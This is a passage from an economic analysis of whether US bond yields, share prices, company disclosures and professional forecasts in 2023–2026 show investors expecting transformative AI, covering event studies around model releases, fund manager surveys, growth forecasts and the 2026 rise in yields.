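The fall in yields around closed releases is statistically clear. The rise around open ones is borderline, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08, and in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between the two groups is the strongest result, with p-values below 0.01. Yields on 30-year TIPS show the same pattern but moved only about half to two thirds as much, partly because expected inflation rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

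If this finding is right, bond investors are reacting to more than improvements in AI. Open and closed models use much the same technology, and Björkegren found that forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both. He also checked whether model quality or Chinese developers' role in the open models explained the split, and neither did.

Unequal gains would fit best of the explanations above. Profits from a closed model go mostly to its developer and shareholders, while an open model lets any company use AI cheaply. More people can then expect to be better off, and yields would rise, as Chow and colleagues' formula predicts. Similarly, Zhao found that shares in the likely users of AI gained when DeepSeek released R1. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many ordinary companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would also raise rates. The explanation based on safer public debt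 fits less well, because open models should help tax revenue at least as much as closed ones.

His results also undermine part of the later study. Andrews and Farboodi got their clearest result by separating releases that brought the expected date of AGI nearer from those that pushed it back, but he found no meaningful difference between the two groups. However, his sample is different, and the effects of open and closed releases may cancel out within each group. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their 30, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

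### How much the choice of releases matters

Andrews and Farboodi published an earlier version in September 2025, based on only 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024. It also included DeepSeek, for a total of five developers. They used the median change in yields over 15 trading days on each side of a release, and found that yields fell by more than ten basis points at most maturities. The p-value for the 30-year Treasury was 0.038, not corrected for testing many yields at once. In the simple model, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.208 points, about twice the later figure.

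That version also found that yields typically moved no more around releases than around random dates. This counts against the idea that releases bring important news, which should make yields move more than usual in one direction or the other. Andrews and Farboodi had expected these larger moves. Only the direction of the moves was unusual, since yields fell more consistently than chance would suggest.

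The release dates also changed between versions. The 2025 version dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and the 2026 version dates it to 15 May. The 2026 version also replaces OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, with its preview version from September. Both choices are defensible, since a company may announce a model, preview it and release it to everyone on three different days. But moving a date by seven weeks means measuring bond yields over a different period, and with so few events, that could affect the results.

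### Was it AI at all?

Other news could have caused some of the falls in yields. Three of the six dates in 2023 lie between 3 November and 6 December, when yields were already falling fast. The ten-year yield dropped from about 5% in October to below 4% at the end of the year as investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank led frightened investors to buy Treasuries. The windows around two releases in spring 2025 include the tariffs that Donald Trump announced on 2 April. Andrews and Farboodi originally ended their sample at the end of 2024 to avoid such policy changes.

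Andrews and Farboodi tested this result more thoroughly than is usual in event studies. Yields still fall around the good-news releases when they leave out any three dates, although leaving out some combinations makes the fall statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the fall remains after they control for surprises in economic data, share-market volatility and the tone of the news. It is also still unusual at those maturities when they draw the comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. Yields fall in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, though the 2024 result is based on just three good-news releases. A single coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but several might.

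The timing is harder to explain. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. A few outside testers had early access, but it is hard to believe that enough bond traders learned so much two or three weeks ahead. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days before OpenAI released the model, although information about it had been trickling out for months. Investors in chip shares took a week to react to R1 after it became available to download. For early information to explain the fall in yields, bond traders would have had to notice AI news much faster than the people who trade shares in AI companies.

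Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 also showed no lasting unusual movement around the 30 releases. That isn't decisive, because investors may have already expected the releases to be good for Nvidia, and Borri and colleagues found that the most AI-sensitive shares beat the least sensitive ones around major releases. Still, news big enough to move the US government bond market should probably also have moved the share price of the main supplier of AI chips.

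Bond yields probably moved unusually around these releases, and AI may have been the cause. The evidence is much too weak to show which of investors' beliefs about AI changed.

### A reaction is not a correct price

Even if Andrews and Farboodi are right that bond investors respond to AI news, yields could still be far too low. On Chow and colleagues' figures, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 should add 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. If investors give that prospect only a tenth of the weight they should, they add 0.11 points. They might adjust that small amount sensibly after every release, and an event study with enough releases would detect the adjustments, but the yield would still be about one percentage point too low.

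The method also cannot detect a steady spread of belief in transformative AI. It compares yields around releases with yields at other times. If a few more investors came to hold this belief every week, yields would drift on the comparison dates too, and the comparison would remove the drift.

The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026. Thirty falls of about ten basis points each would have lowered it by three percentage points over roughly the same period, so if the falls were real and lasting, something else raised it by about four percentage points. A growing belief in explosive growth may or may not explain part of that increase.

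## What fund managers, banks and official forecasters expect

Bond yields don't show how many investors are thinking about AI or what they expect from it. Company reports, surveys of fund managers and economists' growth forecasts give more direct evidence. In 2026 about 85% of large American companies mentioned AI in their annual reports, but professional forecasters still expected the US economy to grow by about 2% a year over the next decade.

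### Counting mentions of AI

Executives of listed companies discuss their results with analysts on quarterly earnings calls. The data company FactSet searches the transcripts for the term "AI". *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2023) reports that the term appeared on the calls of 177 S&P 500 companies in the second quarter of 2023, against a five-year average of 60. That average implies that roughly 50 companies a quarter, or a tenth of the index, used the term before 2023. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026) reports that it appeared on 337 of 498 calls in the first quarter of 2026.

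Annual reports show similar growth. In the table below, the American figures come from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and the British figures from Jaworski and Sutton's *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). The last row comes from The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

| What the count measures | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 earnings calls that mention AI | About 50 a quarter | 177 (second quarter) | 337 (first quarter of 2026) |
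| US annual reports that mention AI | 19% (2022) | 35% | 51% (2024) |
| British annual reports that mention AI as a risk | 5% (2022) | 10% | 41% (2025) |
| S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk | – | 12% | 83% (2025) |

Mentions of AI on earnings calls have risen much faster than the number of companies mentioning it. The consultancy Accenture found about 500 mentions in early 2022 and more than 30,000 in the third quarter of 2023, a sixtyfold increase (Fortune, 2024). The number of S&P 500 companies using the term rose three- or fourfold over a similar period. Much of the difference is probably due to companies repeating the term. In Europe, the software company SAP alone accounted for 81 of the 1,788 mentions that Bloomberg counted on one quarter's calls (Insurance Journal, 2025).

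Executives who want a higher share price also have a reason to mention AI, whatever they think of it. Butters found that shares in companies that mentioned AI on their latest calls had risen by an average of 13.1% in 2026 by early June, compared with 7.7% for the rest. The median company that mentioned AI rose slightly less than the median company that did not (5.5% against 6.2%), so a few big winners account for the gap, but executives may look only at the average.

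When executives discuss what AI will do, they mostly talk about efficiency. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to classify every sentence about productivity in 490,000 earnings calls. Almost none of these sentences mentioned AI before ChatGPT, but about 15% did by the end of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. Executives therefore expect AI to help their companies, but the study did not measure how large a gain they expect.

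The risks in annual reports are similarly ordinary. Jaworski and Sutton sorted them into ten categories, which do not include human extinction. The most common were competition, cybersecurity and technical failures. To check for gaps, they used a language model to label about 100 passages without preset categories, and every theme fitted one of the ten. They classed the risk disclosures as substantive in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, meaning that the company described a specific danger and what it was doing about it. The other disclosures either named an area of risk without that detail or were generic enough to appear in almost any company's report.

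### Mentions of AGI

Very few companies write about AI that matches or surpasses people. According to The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), 437 of 515 large American companies mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used language related to AGI. Across regulatory filings of all kinds since January 2023, the number of companies that had used such language grew from 8 at the end of June 2025 to 29 about 16 months later. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

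This count is more relevant than the others, but a company can mention AGI without expecting transformative AI. Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, without specifying its effect on economic growth. A company may also use the term to advertise its products, or avoid it because its lawyers don't want to promise anything. All of these counts cover the companies that issue shares rather than the investors whose buying affects share prices.

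The evidence on bond investors is anecdotal. In 2023 a commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay doubted that anyone at a trading firm had estimated how AI timelines would affect interest rates. Since then, the trade publication Risk.net has covered Andrews and Farboodi's research under the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, so some professional bond traders must have at least seen the question.

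### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America published the November results of its monthly survey of fund managers worldwide on 17 November 2026. An AI bubble was the most serious "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, for 34% of respondents, up from 23% in October (Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026)). AI also came first in a separate question about what might disrupt markets (EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026)), and 38% thought companies were spending too much on AI (Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026)).

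The managers had also shifted away from technology shares. The proportion holding more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the proportion holding less, fell from 37% to 12%, the largest drop since June 2006. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that 52% expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending.

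These answers show that fund managers think a lot about AI as an investment that may be overpriced. The answers would be surprising if many managers expected superintelligence in 2028, as Aschenbrenner does, because its arrival that soon would seem to justify far more spending. But a manager could expect superintelligence and still doubt that the companies paying for it will profit.

The survey is a poor test of belief in transformative AI because none of these questions is about it. Between 31% and 33% of managers chose a disorderly rise in bond yields as the biggest tail risk in September and October, and 13% did in November. A manager who expected AI to raise interest rates might have chosen this answer, but so might one who was worried about inflation or government debt. A better test would be to ask managers for the probability that economic growth exceeds 10% a year at some point before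 2040.

### Long-run growth forecasts

Growth forecasts are more direct evidence on that question. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in September 2025, Halperin discussed how far ideas about transformative AI had spread since ChatGPT. He said the average ten-year growth forecast among investment banks and consultancies was "more or less unchanged", although a few individual forecasters had become much more optimistic.

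His observation still held in 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly polls professional forecasters, many of them at banks such as Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank. Its *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) gives a median forecast of 2.1% growth a year over the next ten years, the same as a year earlier. For 2029 the forecasters expected growth of 1.9% and unemployment of 4.4%. They also left their ten-year forecasts for Treasury yields (4%) and share returns (7% a year) unchanged. In the autumn, Kiplinger's *GDP Outlook* still described growth of around 2% as the long-run norm.

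The Philadelphia Fed's panel did change two of its ten-year median forecasts, lowering the one for the return on three-month Treasury bills from 3.17% to 3% a year and raising the one for productivity growth from 1.6% to 1.8%. Output grows roughly as fast as productivity plus the total hours people work, so the unchanged growth forecast implies that the panel now expects hours to grow by about 0.3% a year instead of 0.5%. AI may be the reason for the higher productivity forecast, but the survey has no question about this. After ten years of productivity growth at the new rate, output per hour would be about 2% higher than under the old forecast.

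Most economists who write about AI's effect on growth have figures of this size in mind. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr thought it reasonable to expect an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade, which would leave people about 3% richer than they would otherwise be. Goldman Sachs' economists give a range that also starts at 0.3 points. One scenario in RBC Wealth Management's *The Real Risk & Rewards Of Artificial Intelligence* has a somewhat larger boost, which is compared to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled what might happen by 2030 in a working paper for Anthropic's research institute.

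| Forecast or scenario | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Wynne and Derr's preferred scenario | 0.3 points more |
| Goldman Sachs' economists | 0.3 to 3.0 points more, with a median of 1.5 |
| RBC Wealth Management's boom | 0.5 to 2.5 points more |
| Jones and colleagues' modest scenario | Less than 0.5 points more by 2030 |
| Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario | Growth of 15% a year by 2030 |
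| Transformative AI | Growth of about 30% a year |

Even Goldman's highest figure would raise US growth only to about 5%, and Halperin thought growth at that rate would be hard to detect in interest rates. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and economic growth is half what it would be with transformative AI.

### The Dallas Fed's boom and extinction scenarios

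Some economists who forecast 2% growth have considered much stranger outcomes. Wynne and Derr's chart of US output per person up to 2050 includes one path in which machines learn to produce everything and output shoots upwards, and another in which machines turn against people and output drops to zero. The columnist John Thornhill noted in *Who's right about AI* that central banks rarely model human extinction.

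They put little weight on either path because they saw little evidence for it. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. People at the time thought some of these technologies were at least as important as AI seems now, and none permanently raised the growth rate.

The usual reply is that none of those technologies could do research, while Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI that improves AI. Wynne and Derr take part of this argument seriously and discuss whether AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas. But they also cite evidence that new ideas have become harder to find, with each researcher producing fewer of them. If that continues, AI may be needed just to keep growth at 2%.

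Giving these paths "little weight" is also compatible with low interest rates. If investors think there is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, a ten-year bond is worth 1% less to them, which raises its yield by about 10 basis points. That is too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements. An economist can therefore include extinction in a chart of possible outcomes and still see nothing wrong with bond prices.

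### Timelines longer than ten years

A ten-year forecast made in 2026 ends in 2035, so it can only show whether the forecaster expects transformative AI by then. Someone who expects it in 2050 can forecast 2% growth through 2035 without contradiction.

A 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056, so if investors expected transformative AI in 2050, Chow and colleagues' argument implies that the bond's yield should already be higher. But investors might expect AI to outperform people at all office work by 2050 without expecting growth of 30%, because factories, laboratories and regulators could still hold it back.

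### How an average can hide a minority

Suppose that one forecaster in twenty expects growth of 10% a year and the others expect 2%. The average is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%

A reader who sees only the average would think forecasters had become slightly more optimistic. If the other nineteen had lowered their forecasts from 2% to 1.6%, perhaps because the population is ageing, the average would be back at 2% and the reader would see no change.

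A median can stay the same even when almost half the forecasts change. If 18 of 37 forecasters switched from 2% to 10% and the rest stayed at 2%, the median would still be 2%, although the average would rise to 5.9%. The Philadelphia Fed's unchanged median therefore shows that the typical forecaster has not come to expect a boom, but not how many of the others have.

The same thing can happen with a single forecaster. A forecaster who sees a one-in-five chance of 30% growth from year five, and otherwise expects 2%, has an average expectation of 4.8% a year over the decade, but the most likely outcome is 2%. Economists who give a bank's clients a single number have good reason to report the most likely outcome, because they would look foolish four times out of five if they reported the average.

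The average forecast also doesn't have to match the marginal investor's. In the earlier example, a company has 100 shares and 1,000 people might each own one. If one person in twenty expects a boom and would pay much more for a share, those 50 people each own one. The hundredth-highest offer still comes from someone who expects 2% growth, so the price doesn't change. If one in ten expects a boom, they own all 100 shares, and the price jumps to what they are willing to pay. Yet the average growth forecast is only slightly higher than in the first case, at 2.8% instead of 2.4%.

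For bonds, the wealth of the people who expect rapid growth matters more than their number. If people who expect 10% growth own 1% of all wealth and everyone else expects 2%, the wealth-weighted forecast is 2.08%. If they own 30%, it is 4.4%. In Chow and colleagues' data, real rates rose by about 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth, so these people would add about 4 basis points to real rates in the first case and about 127 in the second. A survey that counts each forecaster once cannot distinguish the two cases.

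### PIMCO's case for buying bonds

Even counting believers by wealth would not be enough if they disagree about how AI will affect bonds. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, reported in a 2026 note that more and more central bankers expect AI to raise the neutral interest rate, the real rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Their reasoning is a mild version of Chow and colleagues' argument. PIMCO thinks AI may lower the neutral rate instead.

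Its proxy for the neutral rate was the real rate that bond prices imply for a five-year loan starting in five years. That rate had risen by about 100 basis points since January 2023. But it fell by a combined 100 basis points, an average of 2.3 a day, on the 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, so it must have risen by about 200 on all the other days combined.

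PIMCO does not report a test of whether this could be chance. If the rate normally moves about six basis points a day, the changes on 43 random days would typically add up to about 40 basis points in either direction, so a total of 100 would be unusual. This gives some support to Andrews and Farboodi's finding, but both studies look at many of the same releases, so the same coincidences could affect both. The timing also differs, because in their study yields began to fall two or three weeks before a release.

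PIMCO offers two explanations for the fall in long-term yields around releases, extra saving by worried workers and healthier public finances. Economists had already suggested both. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for locking up their money for years. It concludes that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth.

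PIMCO's note shows that at least one very large bond investor has studied the question and sees AI as a reason to buy bonds, though PIMCO also sells bond funds and so has an interest in that conclusion. The note is about lost jobs and higher productivity, not growth of 30% a year or extinction. If other bond managers see AI the same way, more attention to it could push yields down.

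## The rise in bond yields and the fall in AI shares in 2026

Anyone who bought long-term Treasuries early in 2026 had lost money by the autumn, although PIMCO saw AI as a reason to buy bonds. Trading Economics' *United States 10 Year TIPS Yield* puts the ten-year yield at 4.06% on 25 February, three days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Mortgage News Daily's *Exciting Times, But Don't Get Too Excited* (2026) reports a peak of about 5.35% in early October. The rise could be the signal of transformative AI that Chow and colleagues looked for in 2023, or it could have more ordinary causes.

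### How far real yields have risen

| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (average) | −0.92% | −0.20% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| Late 2025 | 1.84% (20 November) | 2.58% (December) |
| Latest month | 2.78% (October 2026) | 2.73% (May 2026) |

Most of these figures are official monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The ten-year figure for late 2025 comes from a Treasury auction reported in TipsWatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025).

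The thirty-year real yield has probably risen further since May. The yield on ordinary thirty-year bonds rose from 4.71% on 25 February to 5.43% on 15 October. If investors' inflation forecasts stayed the same, the real yield was about 3.2% in mid-October.

About two thirds of the rise in the ten-year real yield since 2021 came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the yield had already reached 1.52%. The yield rose 0.6 points in the four months to October 2026, from FRED's June figure of 2.18%. October's yield was the highest since November 2008, but only slightly above the 2.69% of June 2007, when hardly any investors were thinking about transformative AI.

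Halperin told Roytburg in September 2026 that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates. If growth reached 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, and he said effects of that size would "swamp everything else". He concluded that the signal had not appeared, although real rates had climbed three to four points since 2021.

By his rule, the increase of 0.94 percentage points since November 2025 would correspond to about one extra point of growth a year for a decade, if growth were the only cause. In Chow and colleagues' data, real rates rose by only 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth, so the same increase would correspond to nearly two extra points. Either would be very good for the economy, but neither would bring growth close to 30%.

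### What a yield is made of

An investor who wants to lend to the US government for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or make a very short loan and keep renewing it. The bond has to pay what the investor expects to earn by renewing, plus a term premium for the risk of holding a long bond. Economists therefore split the yield into three parts, each averaged over the ten years:

yield = expected inflation + expected real short-term rate + term premium

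Expected growth should mainly raise the middle part. The table splits the ten-year yield on two dates a year apart, in percentage points.

| Part of the yield | 20 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 2.16 | 2.20 | +0.04 |
| Expected real short-term rate | 0.90 | 1.52 | +0.62 |
| Term premium | 1.11 | 1.31 | +0.20 |
| Ten-year yield | 4.17 | 5.04 | +0.87 |

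The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* gives the yield, the term premium and the expected short-term rate. Before subtracting inflation, the expected short-term rate was 3.06% on the first date and 3.72% on the second. The inflation figures are the gap between the yields on ordinary bonds and TIPS. The figure for the second date uses yields from three days earlier, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports as 5.12% for ordinary ten-year bonds and 2.92% for TIPS. The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

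On these figures, about 70% of the rise came from higher expected real rates and almost none from expected inflation. TipsWatch warned that its gap of 2.16 points might be an outlier, because investors doubted the accuracy of coming inflation figures. If the true gap was nearer 2.3 points, expected inflation fell slightly over the year and expected real rates rose by even more.

The division between expected rates and the term premium is much less certain, because nobody can observe either directly. In *Lawler* (McBride, 2026), the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three Federal Reserve models. In the San Francisco and New York models, almost all of the rise in the ten-year yield between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026 came from expected short-term rates. In the Federal Reserve Board's model, slightly less than half came from the term premium. Lawler concluded that investors had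 noticeably raised their forecasts of real rates.

Covitz and Engstrom (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the years before in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*. They studied the rate that bond prices imply for a one-year loan starting in nine years, which had risen sharply. They estimated that its risk premium had gone up by about two percentage points over a few years. Expected inflation, the premium for inflation risk and expected real short-term rates had moved too little to explain the rise, so by elimination they attributed it to a premium for other risks, namely supply shocks and government debt.

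Covitz and Engstrom's method could easily miss a growing belief in transformative AI. They measured expected real rates using surveys of economists, past short-term rates and an estimate of the neutral rate. If bond investors had started to expect explosive growth in the 2030s while the surveyed economists had not, the difference would have appeared in their estimate of the risk premium. Their figures therefore show that the rise in distant rates goes beyond what forecasters expect, but not that investors fear debt.

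### Four explanations for the rise

Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consultancy RSM, blamed the rise in yields on inflation and the Iran war. He wrote in RSM's *Market Minute* in October 2026 that the energy shock was in its eighth month and that the Federal Reserve would have to raise interest rates. Producer prices had risen by 6.3% in the year to September. The Capital Spectator's *10‑Year Yield Premium Rises on Inflation Risk and Fed Uncertainty* also pointed to the war and to doubts about the Federal Reserve's plans. It estimated that the ten-year yield in July was 51 basis points above fair value.

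Inflation can raise real yields even if nobody expects it to last. If investors trust the Federal Reserve to bring inflation down, they will expect it to do so by keeping short-term rates high. This could explain why yields rose even though investors' ten-year inflation forecasts hardly changed. The San Francisco Fed's figures fit this explanation quite well. Between the two dates in the table, the expected short-term rate rose by 1.06 percentage points over the next two years, compared with 0.66 points over ten years. However, these figures also imply an average rise of about 0.56 points over the other eight years, and the Fed would probably not need to keep rates high for that long in response to one energy shock.

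Robin Brooks, an economist who writes a newsletter on bond markets, thinks yields have risen because public debt is growing out of control and lenders want a higher return. Covitz and Engstrom cite official projections that US debt will approach 120% of yearly output in about ten years, more than at the end of the Second World War. They suggest that debt and recessions could make each other worse, since a recession reduces the government's ability to pay and higher yields make a recession more likely.

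Many investors and analysts also see borrowing for data centres as a cause of the rise in yields, according to National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). Campbell's *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* (2026) and Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also make this case, arguing that technology companies now compete with the government for lenders. The Korea Daily's *US Long-Term Treasury Yields Surge* (2026) reported a 12-year high in the term premium and blamed both public debt and demand for AI investment.

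The best evidence for this explanation comes from AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia. Its economists Leilei Lu and Dora Xia studied 14 announcements of new bonds by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. Real yields rose by 3.1 basis points more, and the term premium by 2.5. Expected inflation did not change significantly.

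The five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months of 2026, with an average maturity of 16.5 years. The US Treasury raised $800 billion through bonds of ten years or more over the same period. If none of the 14 increases had faded, they would add up to about 43 basis points, or 29% of the rise in the ten-year real yield since January 2023. That sum could understate the effect, because investors often expect a large deal before the company announces it, or greatly overstate it, because a one-day rise may disappear within a week. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*, found that experts still disagreed about the effect.

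In the studies of model releases, by contrast, yields fell around the releases. AI may well push yields up when companies borrow to build data centres and down when they release better models, in which case the total effect could be to raise or lower yields.

The last explanation is that investors expect faster growth. Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thinks yields rose largely because the economy grew faster than expected, with AI construction as a major cause. Lawler noted that forecasts of real rates began to rise at about the time borrowing for AI surged, and thought the two might be connected. Both describe a strong economy during a construction boom, not the effects of transformative AI.

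More than one of these explanations could be true. Mortgage News Daily's *No Surprise* (2026) said in early October that there was no convenient single cause, but that several could be contributing at any time.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, reached a record in October despite rising bond yields. AI shares then fell in several stages.

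The first worry was financing. In mid-October the bonds of the data-centre company CoreWeave fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and loans for large data-centre projects also lost value. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return. Gartner projected only $3.6 trillion. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, and lost a quarter of their value over the two months.

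On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters listed worries about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. On 4 December, disappointing revenue at OpenAI set off another fall of about 2.4%, to 24,187, only slightly lower than on 5 November.

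Investors were worried about loans, profits and building permits, and there is little sign that they thought AI had stopped improving. But their worry about returns suggests that they did not expect transformative AI before 2030. Gartner's shortfall is $4.9 trillion over several years, whereas growth of 30% would add about $36 trillion to world output in a single year. Investors who expected transformative AI by then would hardly worry that there would be too little money to collect, although they could still worry about which companies would collect it.

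### Why did yields fall in October but not in November?

If AI had caused the rise in yields, bad news about AI should have lowered them. Analysts used the fall in AI shares to check this and reached different conclusions.

On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by ten. This was surprising because two inflation reports that week had been worse than expected, which normally pushes yields up. Yardeni said yields fell because investors feared the end of the AI construction boom and had lowered their forecasts of economic growth.

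The pattern across maturities doesn't fit this very well. A construction slump would mostly affect the next year or two, but the two-year yield fell only slightly while the longest-maturity yields fell most. The inflation reports may have held up the two-year yield. But RSM also estimated that the term premium dropped by 0.21 points between 9 and 16 October, which is most of the ten-year yield's fall from its peak. That looks more like what RSM described, investors moving money out of shares and into safe bonds, than a change in growth forecasts. Mortgage News Daily said yields had risen so far that bonds looked cheap, so some investors would have bought them anyway.

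Three weeks later, Brooks (2026) ran his test in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calling the November sell-off a "natural experiment". He looked at the rate that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years. If the AI boom had been pushing up long-term yields, this rate should have fallen with AI shares. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but this rate did not, so he concluded that government deficits had caused its rise.

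Brooks also used the jobs report of 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, 95,000 more than forecasters had expected, which was about 1.2 times the usual size of such surprises. The two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks thought this was more than one would expect if US growth depended heavily on AI, because investors who had just become gloomy about AI would then have reacted less than usual to good news about jobs.

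The test of distant rates is quite good evidence against data-centre borrowing as the main cause. The technology companies' bonds have long maturities, so the prospect of fewer being issued should have lowered long-term yields. But the elections that set off the sell-off may also have changed what investors expected from taxes and government spending. That could have pushed distant rates up at the same time, and a week of data isn't enough to separate the two effects.

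The test has much less to do with transformative AI. Stricter building permits might delay transformative AI by a year or two, but an investor who expected explosive growth in the late 2030s would still expect it, and would have no reason to demand a different interest rate on a loan from 2036 to 2046. If AI lowers yields, as PIMCO believes, bad news about AI should raise them.

Neither episode had a lasting effect on yields. By 6 November, yields on mortgage bonds, which follow Treasury yields closely, had dropped to half a point below their October high, according to figures from Lawler published by McBride. They jumped by 0.4 points the following week after another bad inflation report and warnings from Federal Reserve officials, reversing almost all of the fall since mid-October, according to McBride. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. Inflation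 news appears to have moved real yields by almost 0.3 points in ten days, about as much as the AI scare had lowered the ordinary ten-year yield in October.

### What transformative AI should do to yields

If investors had come to expect transformative AI, real yields, which exclude expected inflation, should have risen. The ten-year real yield did rise, by 1.13 percentage points between 25 February and 16 November 2026, slightly more than the ordinary yield. But central banks also raise real yields when they fight inflation, so the rise alone is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

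The maturities that rose most should depend on investors' timelines. If they expect a boom to begin in the 2030s, rates for the 2030s and later should rise far more than rates for the next two years. In 2026 the opposite happened:

| Maturity | Yield on 25 February | Yield on 15 October | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3.49% | 4.77% | 1.28 |
| Ten years | 4.06% | 5.10% | 1.04 |
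| Thirty years | 4.71% | 5.43% | 0.72 |

People who expected to be rich in 2035 might start spending now, which would raise short-term rates as well. But few lenders would let them borrow against an AI boom that has not happened, and the war is a simpler explanation of the pattern.

The earlier part of the rise, by contrast, was larger at longer maturities. From January 2023 to May 2026 the thirty-year real yield rose by 1.3 points, while the ten-year real yield rose by only about 0.8, based on the end-of-May figure in ConvexTrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. Since a thirty-year yield is roughly an average over thirty years, rates for the last twenty of those years must have risen by about 1.6 points. This could be because investors gradually came to believe that transformative AI would arrive after the mid-2030s, or because they worried about government debt, which official projections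 show growing throughout the period they cover.

A third condition is that yields should rise in many countries, because the effects of explosive growth or extinction would not be limited to one country. Brooks and RSM both describe strained public finances in other rich countries as well as in the United States. In October, traders disagreed about whether French yields were pushing American yields up or down. But higher oil prices and rising public debt also affect many countries, so a worldwide rise in yields would not show that AI was the cause. Comparing countries with high and low public debt would be more useful, because if real yields had risen just as much where governments borrow little, debt would be a poor explanation.

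The size of the rise is the hardest condition to judge. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should add 6.5 percentage points to the thirty-year real rate, and that a 20% chance by 2043 should add 1.1 points. The rate has risen 1.3 points since January 2023, far less than the first figure but slightly more than the second. However, the resulting yield, 2.73% in May, is also close to the 2.8% that their model gives if transformative AI never arrives.

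## What AI companies disclose to investors and what stays private

Bond yields and share prices can reflect only what investors know, and much of the best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from inside a few companies. Until November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important, were private, so they did not have to publish accounts or describe their risks to the public. Anthropic then sold shares on the stock market and had to do both.

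### Anthropic's share offering

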